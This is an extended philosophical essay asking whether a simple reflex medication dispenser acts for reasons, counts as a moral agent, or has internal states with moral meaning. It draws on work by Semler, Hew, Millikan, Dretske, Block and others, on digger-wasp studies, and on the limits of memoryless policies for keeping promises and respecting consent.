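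The patient's refusal is a reason why the dispenser holds the dose. To act for that reason, the dispenser would also have to take the refusal to count in favour of holding the dose, and nothing in its four rules does this. The refusal causes the dispenser to hold the dose by closing a circuit, much as oversleeping causes someone to stay in bed.

Suppose the patient rolls over in his sleep and presses the refusal button with his elbow. The dispenser holds the dose and calls the nurse. The nurse might at first think he had refused, but once she saw that he was asleep, she would no longer think she had a reason to withhold the medicine. She was responding to what she believed was a refusal, and the button press was only her evidence for it. The dispenser responds to the button press itself, so it would hold the dose even if someone explained that the press was an accident.

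Philosophers who think machines don't act for reasons disagree about what machines lack. Some of their arguments would exclude only simple devices, while others would exclude nearly any machine that people could build.

### Intending to act

Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers can't be moral agents because they lack mental states, in particular what she called "intendings to act". On her account, behaviour counts as action only if it comes from states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. She accepts that computers have a place in morality, since people design them for a purpose and use them to carry out their own intentions, but she thinks this makes them part of human action and not agents in their own right.

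This argument seems right about the dispenser. Its behaviour serves the purpose of the people who built it, and we can explain everything it does without giving it an intention of its own. The argument is weaker against machines in general. Hew (2015), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, objects that claims like Johnson's need a defence, because other philosophers hold that the brain produces intentions even though it is a deterministic system. If a brain can do that, it isn't obvious why a computer never could.

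### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two arguments about weapons that choose their own targets. The first is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a list of rules. The second is that even if somebody could, a machine might make every decision a good soldier would make without making any of them for the right reasons.

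Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon with two human soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnic group, though he obeys all the laws of war. The other is a sociopath who isn't moved at all by moral reasons. Most of us would object to an army that recruited such men on purpose, even if they never killed anyone unlawfully. Purves and colleagues think we should object to autonomous weapons for the same reason.

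The comparison with the racist is poor because the machine has no vile motive. The sociopath is a closer comparison, but part of our worry about him is surely that he might do something terrible as soon as it suited him. If we could guarantee that he never would, as we can with the dispenser, much of that worry would go, and it's hard to say how much of the objection would be left.

The blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the situation, and a machine without any moral judgement that does so only 5 per cent of the time. It seems odd to prefer the soldier and accept four times as many wrongful attacks so that somebody can have the right reasons. Purves and colleagues reply that just war theory requires combatants to have the right intentions,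 but concede that their objection can be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than people. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects their argument as unsound.

An ordinary landmine explodes when somebody steps on it, but a more advanced one might distinguish soldiers from civilians. Purves and colleagues admit that their objection would apply only to the advanced mine, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, whereas the ordinary mine doesn't choose anyone. By the same reasoning, the objection doesn't apply to a reflex agent like the dispenser. The dispenser can't act for the right reasons, but it also doesn't make a decision that somebody should have made for the right reasons, because the people who wrote its table made that decision.

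### Feeling the pull of a reason

Carissa Véliz (2021) holds that algorithms are "moral zombies". A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that when we consider an action, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves us to act or to hold back. An agent that has never felt anything can't be moved in this way, so it can't respond to such reasons. To sympathise with other people, we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though we needn't have felt every kind of pain.

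If Véliz is right, giving the dispenser a memory, a model of the patient and a list of principles wouldn't bring it any closer to being a moral agent. Winfield's robot, which simulates a human falling into a hole and rates the danger as 10, wouldn't be any closer either, because it feels nothing when it assigns that rating.

Semler replies that people often do the right thing without any such feeling. They may follow an argument to its conclusion, or act against a strong feeling that they think is misleading. We can also understand that hurting an octopus is wrong, although we have no idea what its pain is like. She admits that her examples all involve people who have felt something, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She therefore concludes only that those who require consciousness must explain what it adds once an agent already knows that pain is bad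 and what causes it.

### Standing behind a judgement

In a 2007 article on military robots, Robert Sparrow asked whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the robot would be responsible if a robot committed a war crime. He thought the robot couldn't be responsible, because a moral agent has to be something other people can punish, and they can't punish something that can't suffer.

He later added a different argument, that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, who will have to live with the decision, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. If an experienced nurse tells a trainee never to override a refusal, the trainee can ask whether the nurse has always kept to this herself and what she lost by doing so. The nurse can take responsibility for her judgement or be ashamed of it. A machine that printed the same sentence would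 have no such life, so its claim would lack the force that comes from one.

Sparrow argues that authority is part of what we look for when we ask somebody for moral advice, and that a machine couldn't have it. One might object that good advice is equally good whoever gives it. For example, it is wrong to override a competent patient's refusal even if we hear this from a hypocrite or read it on a printout. Sparrow can accept that this statement is true whatever its source and still deny that a machine could have the authority to make it.

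The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats blame as an engineering problem instead. Military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so a useful one would need to interpret human expressions of blame and respond appropriately. Such a robot might improve when people blamed it, but this wouldn't satisfy Sparrow if the robot still couldn't suffer. The dispenser doesn't meet even the engineering requirement, because blaming it doesn't change its table.

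### What a reflex agent lacks on Semler's account

Semler is the most useful of these writers for judging a simple machine, because she drops the requirement of consciousness and details the requirements that remain. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, which can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Such an agent needs four capacities, and she divides one, responsiveness to moral reasons, into three parts. The dispenser compares with her list as follows.

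| Capacity | What it requires | The dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Beliefs, desires and intentions that cause behaviour in the right way | One input goes with refusal, but nothing works like a desire |
| Moral concepts | Using concepts such as wrongness accurately and in sophisticated ways | None |
| Responsiveness: sensitivity | Identifying morally relevant features as morally relevant | Detects refusals, but not as morally relevant |
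| Responsiveness: recognition | Treating a feature as counting for or against an action | Has an order of rules, but no considerations |
| Responsiveness: control | Weighing reasons, and acting differently if the reasons are different | Acts differently, but weighs nothing |
| Moral understanding | Following and giving explanations, and applying them to similar cases | None |

The dispenser comes closest to meeting the requirement of control. It would have dispensed the dose if the patient hadn't refused, so its behaviour varies with a morally relevant fact. A mousetrap's doesn't, since it snaps shut on a child's finger just as it does on a mouse. But Semler also expects an agent to weigh competing reasons and adapt its decision to them. The dispenser doesn't do this, because it always applies its allergy rule before its refusal rule, however slight the allergy.

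The dispenser fails more completely with concepts. Semler suggests that anyone who has concepts can recombine them. If you can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, you can also think that cats are cute. Someone who understands that a patient has refused a medicine can also understand that the patient has refused lunch, or that a visitor has refused to leave. The dispenser has only a single line that is either on or off, which it can't combine with anything.

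Even a reflex agent much larger than the dispenser would fail Semler's first condition. We could imagine one whose percept was a whole page of text describing a case, with a lookup table that contained the right answer and a good explanation for every possible page. It would have no memory, but it might pass any written test of moral understanding that fitted on one page. In Semler's example, an agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. The larger agent would fail the condition because its table links each page directly to an answer, without combining a belief with a desire.

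Semler also takes it as obvious that a moral agent needs information that is available to its other mental systems, such as memory and reasoning. She calls this access consciousness and distinguishes it from feeling. A simple reflex agent has no such systems, so her account excludes every simple reflex agent even though she rejects the consciousness requirement. She says that cash machines and simple chatbots don't qualify. Toddlers can act, but they don't qualify either because they lack moral concepts.

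### Tracing the rules back to their suppliers

Hew avoids questions about minds altogether and asks where an agent's rules came from. He counts an agent as a moral agent if it deserves praise or blame for what it does. His argument goes as follows:

1. A mousetrap deserves no praise. It follows a rule (if the pressure on the trigger exceeds a threshold, release the trap) which people supplied when they designed, built and set it.
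2. In general, if outside humans supplied all of a system's rules, the system deserves no praise.
3. If another machine supplied the rules, we should ask who supplied that machine's rules, and so on.
4. If every chain of suppliers ends in outside humans, the system isn't a moral agent, and those humans are responsible for what it does.
5. With any technology we can foresee, every chain does end in outside humans.

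In symbols, S is the system, S′ is something that supplied S with rules, S″ is something that supplied S′, and S⁽ⁿ⁾ is the supplier n steps back. S is not a moral agent if, for every such chain, there is a finite n for which

S⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is a human external to S, S′, …, S⁽ⁿ⁾.

For the mousetrap, n = 0, because its immediate suppliers are human. n is also 0 for the dispenser, because its makers wrote its four rules. If a learning program had produced the dispenser's table, the program would be S′, its programmer would be S″, and n would be 1. Hew says his argument also covers a program that rewrites itself, because the part that does the rewriting stays as the programmer wrote it. He says it covers programs that evolve too, because people specify how they reproduce and which survive.

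Hew describes only one exception, in which two machines supply each other's rules. One machine builds another, which then rewrites the first until none of the rules from its human makers remain. Anyone tracing the source of the rules would go back and forth between the machines without ever reaching a human. Hew says that nobody yet knows how to build such a pair, but doesn't claim that it is impossible.

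The step from the mousetrap to all machines is weak. A mousetrap deserves no praise, but that might be because it has no beliefs, no desires or no concept of a mouse, so the example doesn't show that it is disqualified because humans supplied its rules. Nobody supplied the rules of the dispenser that got its table through a wiring accident, so Hew's criterion doesn't exclude it, yet it deserves no more praise than the one with a designer. This doesn't refute Hew, who claims only that some things fail his test, not that everything else is a moral agent. But it suggests that the dispenser's real shortcoming is something other than where its rules came from.

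One of Hew's own replies supports the same conclusion. A reviewer asked whether human responsibility might dwindle if machines built other machines over a huge number of generations. Hew answers that if the last product is a mousetrap, the earlier machines make no difference to it, so they can't change whether it deserves praise. This reply is convincing, but it assumes that what a thing deserves depends on what it is like now, whereas under his criterion it depends only on the thing's history.

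### Whether people supply their own rules

People get many of their rules and values from parents and teachers. If all of a nurse's rules could be traced back to people like these, Hew's criterion would imply that she deserved no credit either.

Hew answers that an adult in her right mind is one of her own suppliers. One chain then keeps leading from the nurse back to herself and never reaches an outside human. This gives the result he wants, but he assumes that result instead of arguing for it. He proposes that we count adults as their own suppliers because people ordinarily regard them as moral agents and his criterion should agree with that view.

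A learning program can change its rules, but Hew disqualifies it because the part that makes the changes is fixed. People may have a fixed part too. For example, the way brain cells strengthen their connections may be much the same throughout life. If so, even though the nurse has thought about what she learned, kept some of it and rejected the rest, she differs from the program mainly in that her fixed part came from evolution rather than a programmer.

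Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that designed systems are generally not autonomous, and so not responsible, because the sources of their actions lie in another agent's choices. Evolution isn't an agent, so the traits we evolved don't make our actions someone else's. He therefore thinks the best way to produce an artificial moral agent is to let it evolve.

This explains why a human supplier might matter, but the explanation is incomplete. Suppose scientists chose every gene of a child, who grew up to be an ordinary nurse. If she respected a patient's refusal, most of us would credit her and not the scientists, who had little control over that decision and probably never thought about it. Credit seems to depend on how much the suppliers settled in advance, and the dispenser's makers settled everything. Hew is therefore right about the dispenser, even if his criterion is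 wrong about people.

### Bees, chimpanzees and humans

Animals suggest that there are stages between acting for reasons and not doing so. Gudmunsen compares bees, chimpanzees and humans by the range of moral reasons they respond to and by how precisely they respond.

Worker bees share food and die defending the hive. Gudmunsen counts this as responding to a moral reason, roughly that one should help others even when doing so leaves one worse off. Gudmunsen's grounds are that moral words describe the behaviour well and that most moral theories recognise such a reason. But bees respond to very few reasons and can't adjust to unfamiliar situations.

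Chimpanzees do better because emotions and an awareness of what others want mediate their response to a situation. They can also have conflicting desires, which bees show no sign of. Gudmunsen quotes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's description of a chimpanzee with a leafy branch who notices an ally nearby. He hesitates, then stiffly holds out a small bunch of leaves while looking the other way. He seems to want both to share the leaves and to keep them.

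Humans also have concepts and language. We can reason that well-being matters, that anything with interests can fare well or badly, and that animals have interests. From this we can conclude that we owe something to animals we have never met. Gudmunsen uses human ability as his standard for adequate responsiveness, and he thinks chimpanzees don't meet it.

By his test for bees, the dispenser also responds to moral reasons, since we naturally describe its second rule in moral words. Its range is tiny, and its precision is poor because it treats a refused vitamin pill like a refused heart medicine. The Andersons' EthEl, which waits longer when less is at stake, would rank higher.

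However, the test seems too generous. A bee that stings releases a scent that makes other bees more likely to sting, whether or not the danger has passed. The other bees appear to respond to the scent rather than to the hive's need, just as the dispenser responds to the button. We can describe the behaviour in moral terms because natural selection, or a designer, has matched the stimulus to something that matters.

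Gudmunsen doesn't think that enough such responses would make an agent responsible. He imagines an "ultra-bee" that responds to as wide and precise a range of moral reasons as we do, using only inborn dispositions. It would be a perfect reflex agent that always did the right thing, but it would never deserve credit. He says it couldn't be responsible because it couldn't represent its own desires. He offers this partly as an intuition, but it fits the case of the chimpanzee, who can hold back from eating because he has some understanding of his two competing desires.

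### What the view concedes

Wandmacher denies that Moor's weaker ethical agents are agents at all, and treats moral agency as all or nothing rather than a matter of degree. This doesn't rule out moral machines. Moor rejects the claim that no machine could ever have the features of a full ethical agent, and Wandmacher doesn't dispute this. But a moral machine would have to be a full moral agent, and a machine that merely modelled moral behaviour wouldn't count as a lesser kind of moral agent.

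Responsiveness to reasons can come in degrees even if credit requires a certain minimum, just as an exam can have both a range of scores and a pass mark. But a sharp minimum looks too simple when we consider children. We give a six-year-old some credit for sharing her sweets, and more as she comes to understand why sharing matters. The dispenser is a clear case because it is far less responsive to reasons than anything we would give credit to.

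Someone who denies the dispenser credit can still accept that it does the right thing every night and carries its makers' respect for consent. They can also call it a moral factor, as Brey does, and prefer it to a tired nurse who sometimes forgets who has refused what.

Its makers don't automatically deserve the credit either. Their work has moral worth if they added the refusal button because they thought patients had a right to refuse. But if they added it only to avoid lawsuits, they are like Kant's shopkeeper, and nobody involved deserves moral credit, even though patients can rely on the machine to do the right thing.

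## What could give a simple internal state moral meaning

When the dispenser's allergy flag is up, the machine locks the drawer and calls a nurse. Its designers cared about safety, and the machine may embody that value. That doesn't settle whether the flag itself is about anything moral, as a nurse's thought that she mustn't give a patient a certain drug is. To be about something moral, the flag must be about something, and philosophers have disagreed over whether even simpler devices have states that are about anything.

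### The thermostat's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", claimed that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on.

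In a 1983 passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's view that thermostats have beliefs his favourite of the exaggerated claims people had made for computers. But McCarthy claimed less than Searle's mockery suggests. He thought we could legitimately ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was defending them partly as a provocation. The small benefit of ascribing them is that the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure temperature.

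McCarthy also said that we needn't credit the thermostat with the concept "too cold". The sentence "The room is too cold" has separate words for the room and the cold, but this structure belongs to our language, not to the thermostat. Likewise, if we say the dispenser believes that a patient must not have a medicine, the word "must" may belong only to our language.

He compared working out a machine's beliefs to solving a cryptogram. Two different solutions hardly ever fit the same cryptogram unless it is very short, and he doubted that radically different sets of beliefs would fit any system of practical interest equally well. But the dispenser is like a very short cryptogram, because its circuit is simple enough to fit very different interpretations. With other wires attached, the same circuit could run a car park barrier that stays shut and calls an attendant whenever a ticket is unpaid,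 so nothing in the circuit itself makes it about patients.

### What the intentional stance claims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this way of talking into a general theory. We can predict what a system will do from its physics, or from what somebody designed it to do. We can also treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make sensible. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance and defended it in *True Believers* (1981). According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, he was sometimes willing to take this stance even towards a thermostat, and he thought we use it all the time because it works.

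*The intentional stance*, a university course page, presents Dennett's argument that beliefs are more than a convenient fiction. He imagines Martians who can predict everything we do from physics, without ever thinking of us as having beliefs. He says they would still miss something objective, the patterns in our behaviour that only the intentional stance reveals. But he doesn't claim that a system with beliefs must have a sentence stored inside it for each one, and nothing in the theory implies that a thermostat feels cold or deserves credit for warming the room.

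*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. "It wants food" identifies what these cases have in common, which a mechanical account would miss. The dispenser fails this test because one simple circuit explains every time it locks the drawer. If it also rejected out-of-date pills and warned the doctor about harmful drug interactions, each by a separate mechanism, "it is protecting the patient" would identify a pattern that no single circuit diagram showed.

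Even then, we would predict the same behaviour whether we described the machine as believing that the medicine is dangerous or that giving it is wrong. We need some other way to decide between these descriptions.

### What the flag has the function of indicating

Theories of representation try to say what makes a state about one thing and not another. Fred Dretske started from natural signs, such as smoke, which indicates fire. A natural sign can't be mistaken, because if there is no fire, the smoke never indicated one. A representation can be mistaken. If a fuel gauge sticks at "full", it misrepresents an empty tank, because indicating the amount of fuel is still its function. For a state R and a condition F:

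- R indicates F if, in the relevant circumstances, R occurs only when F holds.
- R represents F if R has the function of indicating F.

R misrepresents when it occurs without F but still has the function of indicating F. For example, if a clerk enters one patient's allergy in another's record, the second patient's allergy flag goes up and misrepresents him as allergic.

A gauge gets its function from people. Dretske thought that some animal states acquire functions naturally, through learning, when they come to control a movement because of what they indicate. The dispenser learns nothing, so its flag has only the function that people gave it. They may have wanted it to indicate that the medicine contains a substance listed in the patient's record, or that the medicine would harm the patient. In most cases it indicates both, and we can't tell from Dretske's definition which one is its function.

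### States that describe and direct at once

Ruth Millikan's theory focuses more on what a state is for. In an example she takes from Elizabeth Anscombe, the same grocery list can serve as a shopper's instructions or as a record of what he has bought. If the list doesn't match the bag, the mistake is in the bag in the first case and in the list in the second. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive. She argues that the simplest representations are both at once, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

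Millikan's clearest example is a hen's food call, which means both that there is food here now and that the chicks should come and eat. The call leads directly to movement, so a chick doesn't have to form a belief about the food, recall that it wants to eat, and infer that it should go to the hen. Purely descriptive states are useful only to a creature that can combine them with its goals by inference, so she thinks they evolved later.

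Like Dretske, she uses function to explain error. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. A thing can have a function it rarely performs. The eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for every time it keeps something out of the eye, but its function is still to protect the eye.

The allergy flag fits this pattern well. It describes something about the medicine and directs the machine to lock the drawer, with no inference in between. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* sets out a division of labour that can help identify what the flag describes. A producer makes a sign that matches some state of affairs, so that a consumer can do its job when that state of affairs holds. Here the producer is the record system and the consumer is the lock. If the lock's job is to protect patients from medicines that would hurt them,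 it can do that job only if the medicine is dangerous when the flag is up. Millikan's theory therefore favours the view that the flag describes danger rather than a chemical match, though someone who described the lock's job more narrowly could still defend the match.

### A match, a danger or a wrong

The flag might also mean that somebody ought not to give the patient the medicine. The three readings usually agree, but they differ in unusual cases. The table shows whether a raised flag would be correct on each reading.

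| Case | The medicine matches the record | The medicine would harm the patient | Nobody ought to give the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious allergy, and a safe alternative is available | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The patient has outgrown the allergy and needs the medicine | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Mild allergy, and only this medicine will save the patient's life | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |

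The dispenser locks the drawer in all three cases, so its behaviour can't show which reading is right. Its history doesn't clearly support the moral reading either. The flags would protect patients just as well if the manufacturer fitted them only to avoid lawsuits, so we can explain what they do without mentioning wrongness.

The directive half of the flag's content, which is an instruction to the machine not to dispense, does not by itself supply the missing "ought", because an instruction can direct someone without representing anything as right or wrong. When a kidnapper tells a family not to call the police, the family understands what to do, but the kidnapper has not said that calling the police would be wrong.

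Millikan connects these double-sided states with social norms. She suggests that people often grasp "what teachers do" or "what one does" through a single thought that both describes and prescribes. When a parent says "We don't eat peas with our fingers", the child learns at once what to expect and what to do. She presents this as speculation about human thought and how existing norms spread and remain stable. She doesn't say that hens or bees represent norms. Her examples also include driving on the right and waiting in a queue, so even in people the double-sided form doesn't distinguish moral norms from conventions such as table manners.

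Being double-sided, or both describing a situation and directing action, may not even separate simple states from sophisticated ones. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that adding Millikan's claim about simple states to the core of theories like hers implies that every representation is double-sided. If he is right, a nurse's belief that a patient is allergic is double-sided too, so this form can't be what makes a state primitive or moral.

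### What would make the flag mean "ought not"

A better way to decide whether the state means "dangerous" or "wrong" is to ask what else it does inside the agent. A poisoner who learns that a medicine would harm a patient can conclude, given his aims, that he has found the right drug. Someone who judges that it would be wrong to give the medicine can't use that judgement as a reason to give it, unless she is perverse. She can also conclude that anyone who knowingly gives it is to blame, that the patient needs something else, and that an emergency might change whether giving it is wrong. We would have good reason to interpret a state that supported such inferences as meaning "ought not". The dispenser's flag supports none of them, because it only triggers the lock and the call.

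How an agent responds to new cases is further evidence of whether its internal state has moral meaning. A nurse who thinks it wrong to give a patient something that will hurt him for no good reason will also object when a colleague brings scalding tea or a pill meant for someone else, but the flag can't be raised for tea. EthEl, the Andersons' reminder system, can at least handle a new medicine, though a critic could still say that the numbers it works with represent only harm.

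People also use moral judgements to criticise their own and others' actions. If the dispenser's lock jams and a dose falls out while the flag is up, nothing in the machine registers this as a failure. An engineer could add a circuit that compared each action with the rules and printed "error" when they conflicted. That would be a small step towards criticism, but the circuit would also print "error" when a nurse had forced the drawer open to save a life. To judge that case properly, the machine would need to be able to question the rule.

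These abilities come in degrees, like a child's understanding of why sharing matters, so there may be no exact point at which a state begins to mean "ought not".

### Meaning borrowed from designers

Designers could try to give a raised flag moral meaning by defining it in the manual as "Nobody ought to give this dose". Words get their meanings in much the same way, and a note taped to the drawer could carry the same meaning even though it has no mind.

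Philosophers call meaning of this kind derived intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. A road sign is about something only because people use it in a certain way. Thoughts seem to have original intentionality, since my thought about Paris is about Paris without anyone interpreting it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, held that any intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. Dennett thought the contrast between original and derived intentionality was an illusion. In his view, natural selection designed us much as engineers design machines, and our states also got their meaning from the purposes they served.

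We don't have to decide between them to see that the manual could give the flag a moral meaning for anyone who had read it, just as an author can give one to a sentence. But if someone crossed out "ought not to give this dose" in the manual and wrote "this dose contains penicillin", the machine would behave the same way. Borrowed meaning therefore lets the flag express a moral claim to people, but it isn't enough for that claim to guide the machine.

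Original intentionality would also not be enough by itself to give a state moral meaning, because where a state got its meaning doesn't determine whether that meaning is moral. If Millikan is right, a bee's dance is about nectar even though nobody decided that it should be, but nectar isn't a moral matter.

### The digger wasp

The digger wasp is a harder case than the bee because its behaviour looks so much like care. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there while she goes inside, apparently to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls it in. She lays her eggs beside it, and her young eat it when they hatch.

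In a famous story, a wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside, and an experimenter moves it a few inches away. She drags it back to the entrance and goes inside to check again. The experimenter does this forty times, and the wasp never pulls the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's scientific name, Sphex, for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett referred to the story for thirty years.

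Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, shows that the evidence was mixed from the beginning. The French naturalist Henri Fabre published the test in 1879, having repeated it forty times with one wasp. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps eventually learned to drag the cricket straight in, some after only two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham, two American entomologists, found a wasp of a related species that did the same after four to seven repetitions. The engineer whose 1963 book made the story popular among cognitive scientists left such results out, though one of his listed references mentioned the Peckhams' finding.

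Jane Brockmann published a much more careful test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit to the burrow all fifteen times, while ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had found that some digger wasps go inside partly to turn round, so they have to learn a new movement before they can skip the visit.

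The story therefore doesn't show that wasps are simple automata. But breaking out of the loop doesn't show that a wasp cares about her young either, since she may only have found another way to get a cricket into a hole. A study of a related species provides more evidence about what a wasp's states represent. Gerard Baerends and his wife found that these wasps look after several nests at once. On a visit without prey, the wasp checks how far the larva has grown and how many caterpillars are left, and this affects how many more she brings, even on the next day. The Baerendses used artificial nests so that they could change the contents and watch her adjust.

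So the wasp isn't a simple reflex agent. She seems to have a lasting state that represents how much food a nest needs, but that doesn't mean she represents an obligation to provide it. The state of the nest and the evolutionary advantage of feeding the larva can explain her adjustments, and we have no evidence that she uses anything like "ought" to draw conclusions or to judge another wasp's neglect.

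### The same conversation from a stored table

A wasp behaves differently from a person when tested. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an imaginary machine that doesn't, at least in conversation. Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party always responds sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might decide to answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

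Someone types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and continues in the same way. The machine has to keep track of the conversation so far, so it isn't a simple reflex agent, but all it does is search its list.

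Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. He concludes that two systems could give the same responses to everything anyone might say to them, yet only one be intelligent, because they produce those responses differently. He rules out only processing as crude as the machine's. He imagines Martians with very different mental processes from ours and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

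If Block is right, talking well about ethics doesn't guarantee moral understanding. If someone asked his machine about a patient with an allergy, it would say that giving her the drug was wrong, draw the right conclusions, discuss scalding tea and apologise for an earlier mistake. It would seem to pass every test I might use to show that a state means "ought not", even though its programmers had done all the reasoning in advance. The moral reading therefore depends on whether the agent actually uses the state in inference and criticism, and its words are only evidence that it does.

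Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being through a cosmic accident, so his basic complaint is not about the programmers' contribution. He also thinks that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems could have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. On Dretske's and Millikan's theories of meaning, by contrast, history matters, and the flag in a dispenser that resulted from a wiring accident would be about nothing. Both claims could be true, since a state's history might determine what it is about while the way an agent uses it determines whether the agent is thinking.

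Behaviourists, who define intelligence by what a system does or can do, can reply that nobody could ever build such a machine because its list would be too long. Block answers that behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be logically possible. Dennett proposed adding a requirement that an intelligent system respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. This would exclude the machine, but Block points out that the requirement concerns what happens inside the system, and he was arguing that intelligence depends on exactly that.

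*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but says that its linguistic behaviour already shows this. It compares the machine to a man who courts a woman by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. We can deny him credit for the lines without looking inside his head, but only if we notice the friend. The machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began, so a behaviourist who uses this reply has to count the writing of the list as part of the machine's behaviour, which stretches the word well beyond its usual meaning.

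Block's argument about what intelligence is seems sound, but it gives us little reason to doubt a real speaker's intelligence. Nobody could store all those conversations, so someone who talks sensibly for an hour about cases we have just invented is almost certainly doing something better than looking up answers. The dispenser doesn't raise this difficulty, because it doesn't behave as if it understands that a dose would be wrong, and nothing inside it could function as that understanding.

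## Which moral requirements fit rules that see only the present input

A reflex agent can do what morality requires without representing the requirement, as the dispenser does when it withholds a refused dose. But it can do this reliably only if its present percept determines what it should do. How much of morality meets that condition is partly a mathematical question, but it also depends on whether anyone can write moral requirements as rules.

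### Different duties behind the same percept

Suppose a care home's dispensers can also message a patient's family when she misses a dose. When patients moved in, the home promised 80 per cent of them that it would tell their families and the other 20 per cent that it wouldn't. The dispenser can detect a missed dose but not what the home promised, so it has to treat all the patients alike. If both groups miss doses equally often, always sending the message breaks a promise in 20 per cent of cases, and never sending it breaks one in 80 per cent.

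The same reasoning applies to any reflex agent. Suppose a percept arises in two kinds of situation that call for different actions, with probabilities p and 1 − p. A deterministic reflex agent responds the same way in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. Whatever its rules, its error rate for that percept is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p.

Adding chance doesn't reduce the error rate. If q is the probability that the agent chooses the action that is right in situations of the first kind, its error rate is

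p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The error rate is linear in q, so it is lowest when q is either 0 or 1 and the agent isn't randomising. A dispenser that sent the message 80 per cent of the time, to match the promises, would be wrong in 32 per cent of cases.

The rule with the fewest errors isn't always the best one. If telling a family against the patient's wishes is ten times as bad as failing to tell them, always sending the message does an average harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while never sending it does an average harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The designers then have to decide whether the machine will fail the patients who want their families told or those who don't.

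Many moral requirements are easier to satisfy because they permit more than one action. Let R(w) be the set of actions that morality permits in situation w. A reflex policy can always comply if and only if, for each percept, the same action belongs to R(w) in every situation w that produces that percept. If 80 per cent of the patients had merely given the home permission to tell their families, the dispenser could comply by never sending a message, since the home would not have to use that permission.

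This is why prohibitions usually suit a reflex agent better than duties to take a particular action. A prohibition rules out some actions and leaves the rest open, and often one of those is acceptable whatever situation produced the percept. For the dispenser, that action is usually to lock the drawer and call a nurse.

### Promises, earlier consent and desert

A promise can change what someone ought to do without changing anything a sensor could detect. Suppose a robot told one patient yesterday that it would visit her when the lights went out, and told her neighbour nothing. When the lights go out, the two patients may look the same. Without any record of the promise, the robot can be sure of keeping it only by visiting both.

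Consent fits such rules only partly. The dispenser can respect a refusal that a patient makes now, because the refusal is part of its percept. But surgeons operate on unconscious people who agreed beforehand, and to an agent that sees only the present input, an unconscious patient who agreed looks the same as one who refused.

What people deserve depends on what they have done. Tit-for-tat can reward cooperation and punish defection without memory only because the game supplies the other player's last move. It also can't distinguish a defection that started the quarrel from one that punished its own mistake. A fair-minded player would accept the punishment and go back to cooperating, which requires remembering that it had defected first.

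### Turning the past into a present mark

People often work around this problem by changing what they will see later. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, give the examples of writing a grocery list, tying a string around a finger and leaving a book by the door. They give a reflex agent the same ability by letting it set and clear bits outside itself and including those bits in its input.

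In one problem, a cart has to collect a load at one end of a track and deliver it to the other. The cart can't detect whether it is loaded, so the middle of the track looks the same on both trips. One external bit solves this. The cart sets the bit at the unloading end and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading end and drives left.

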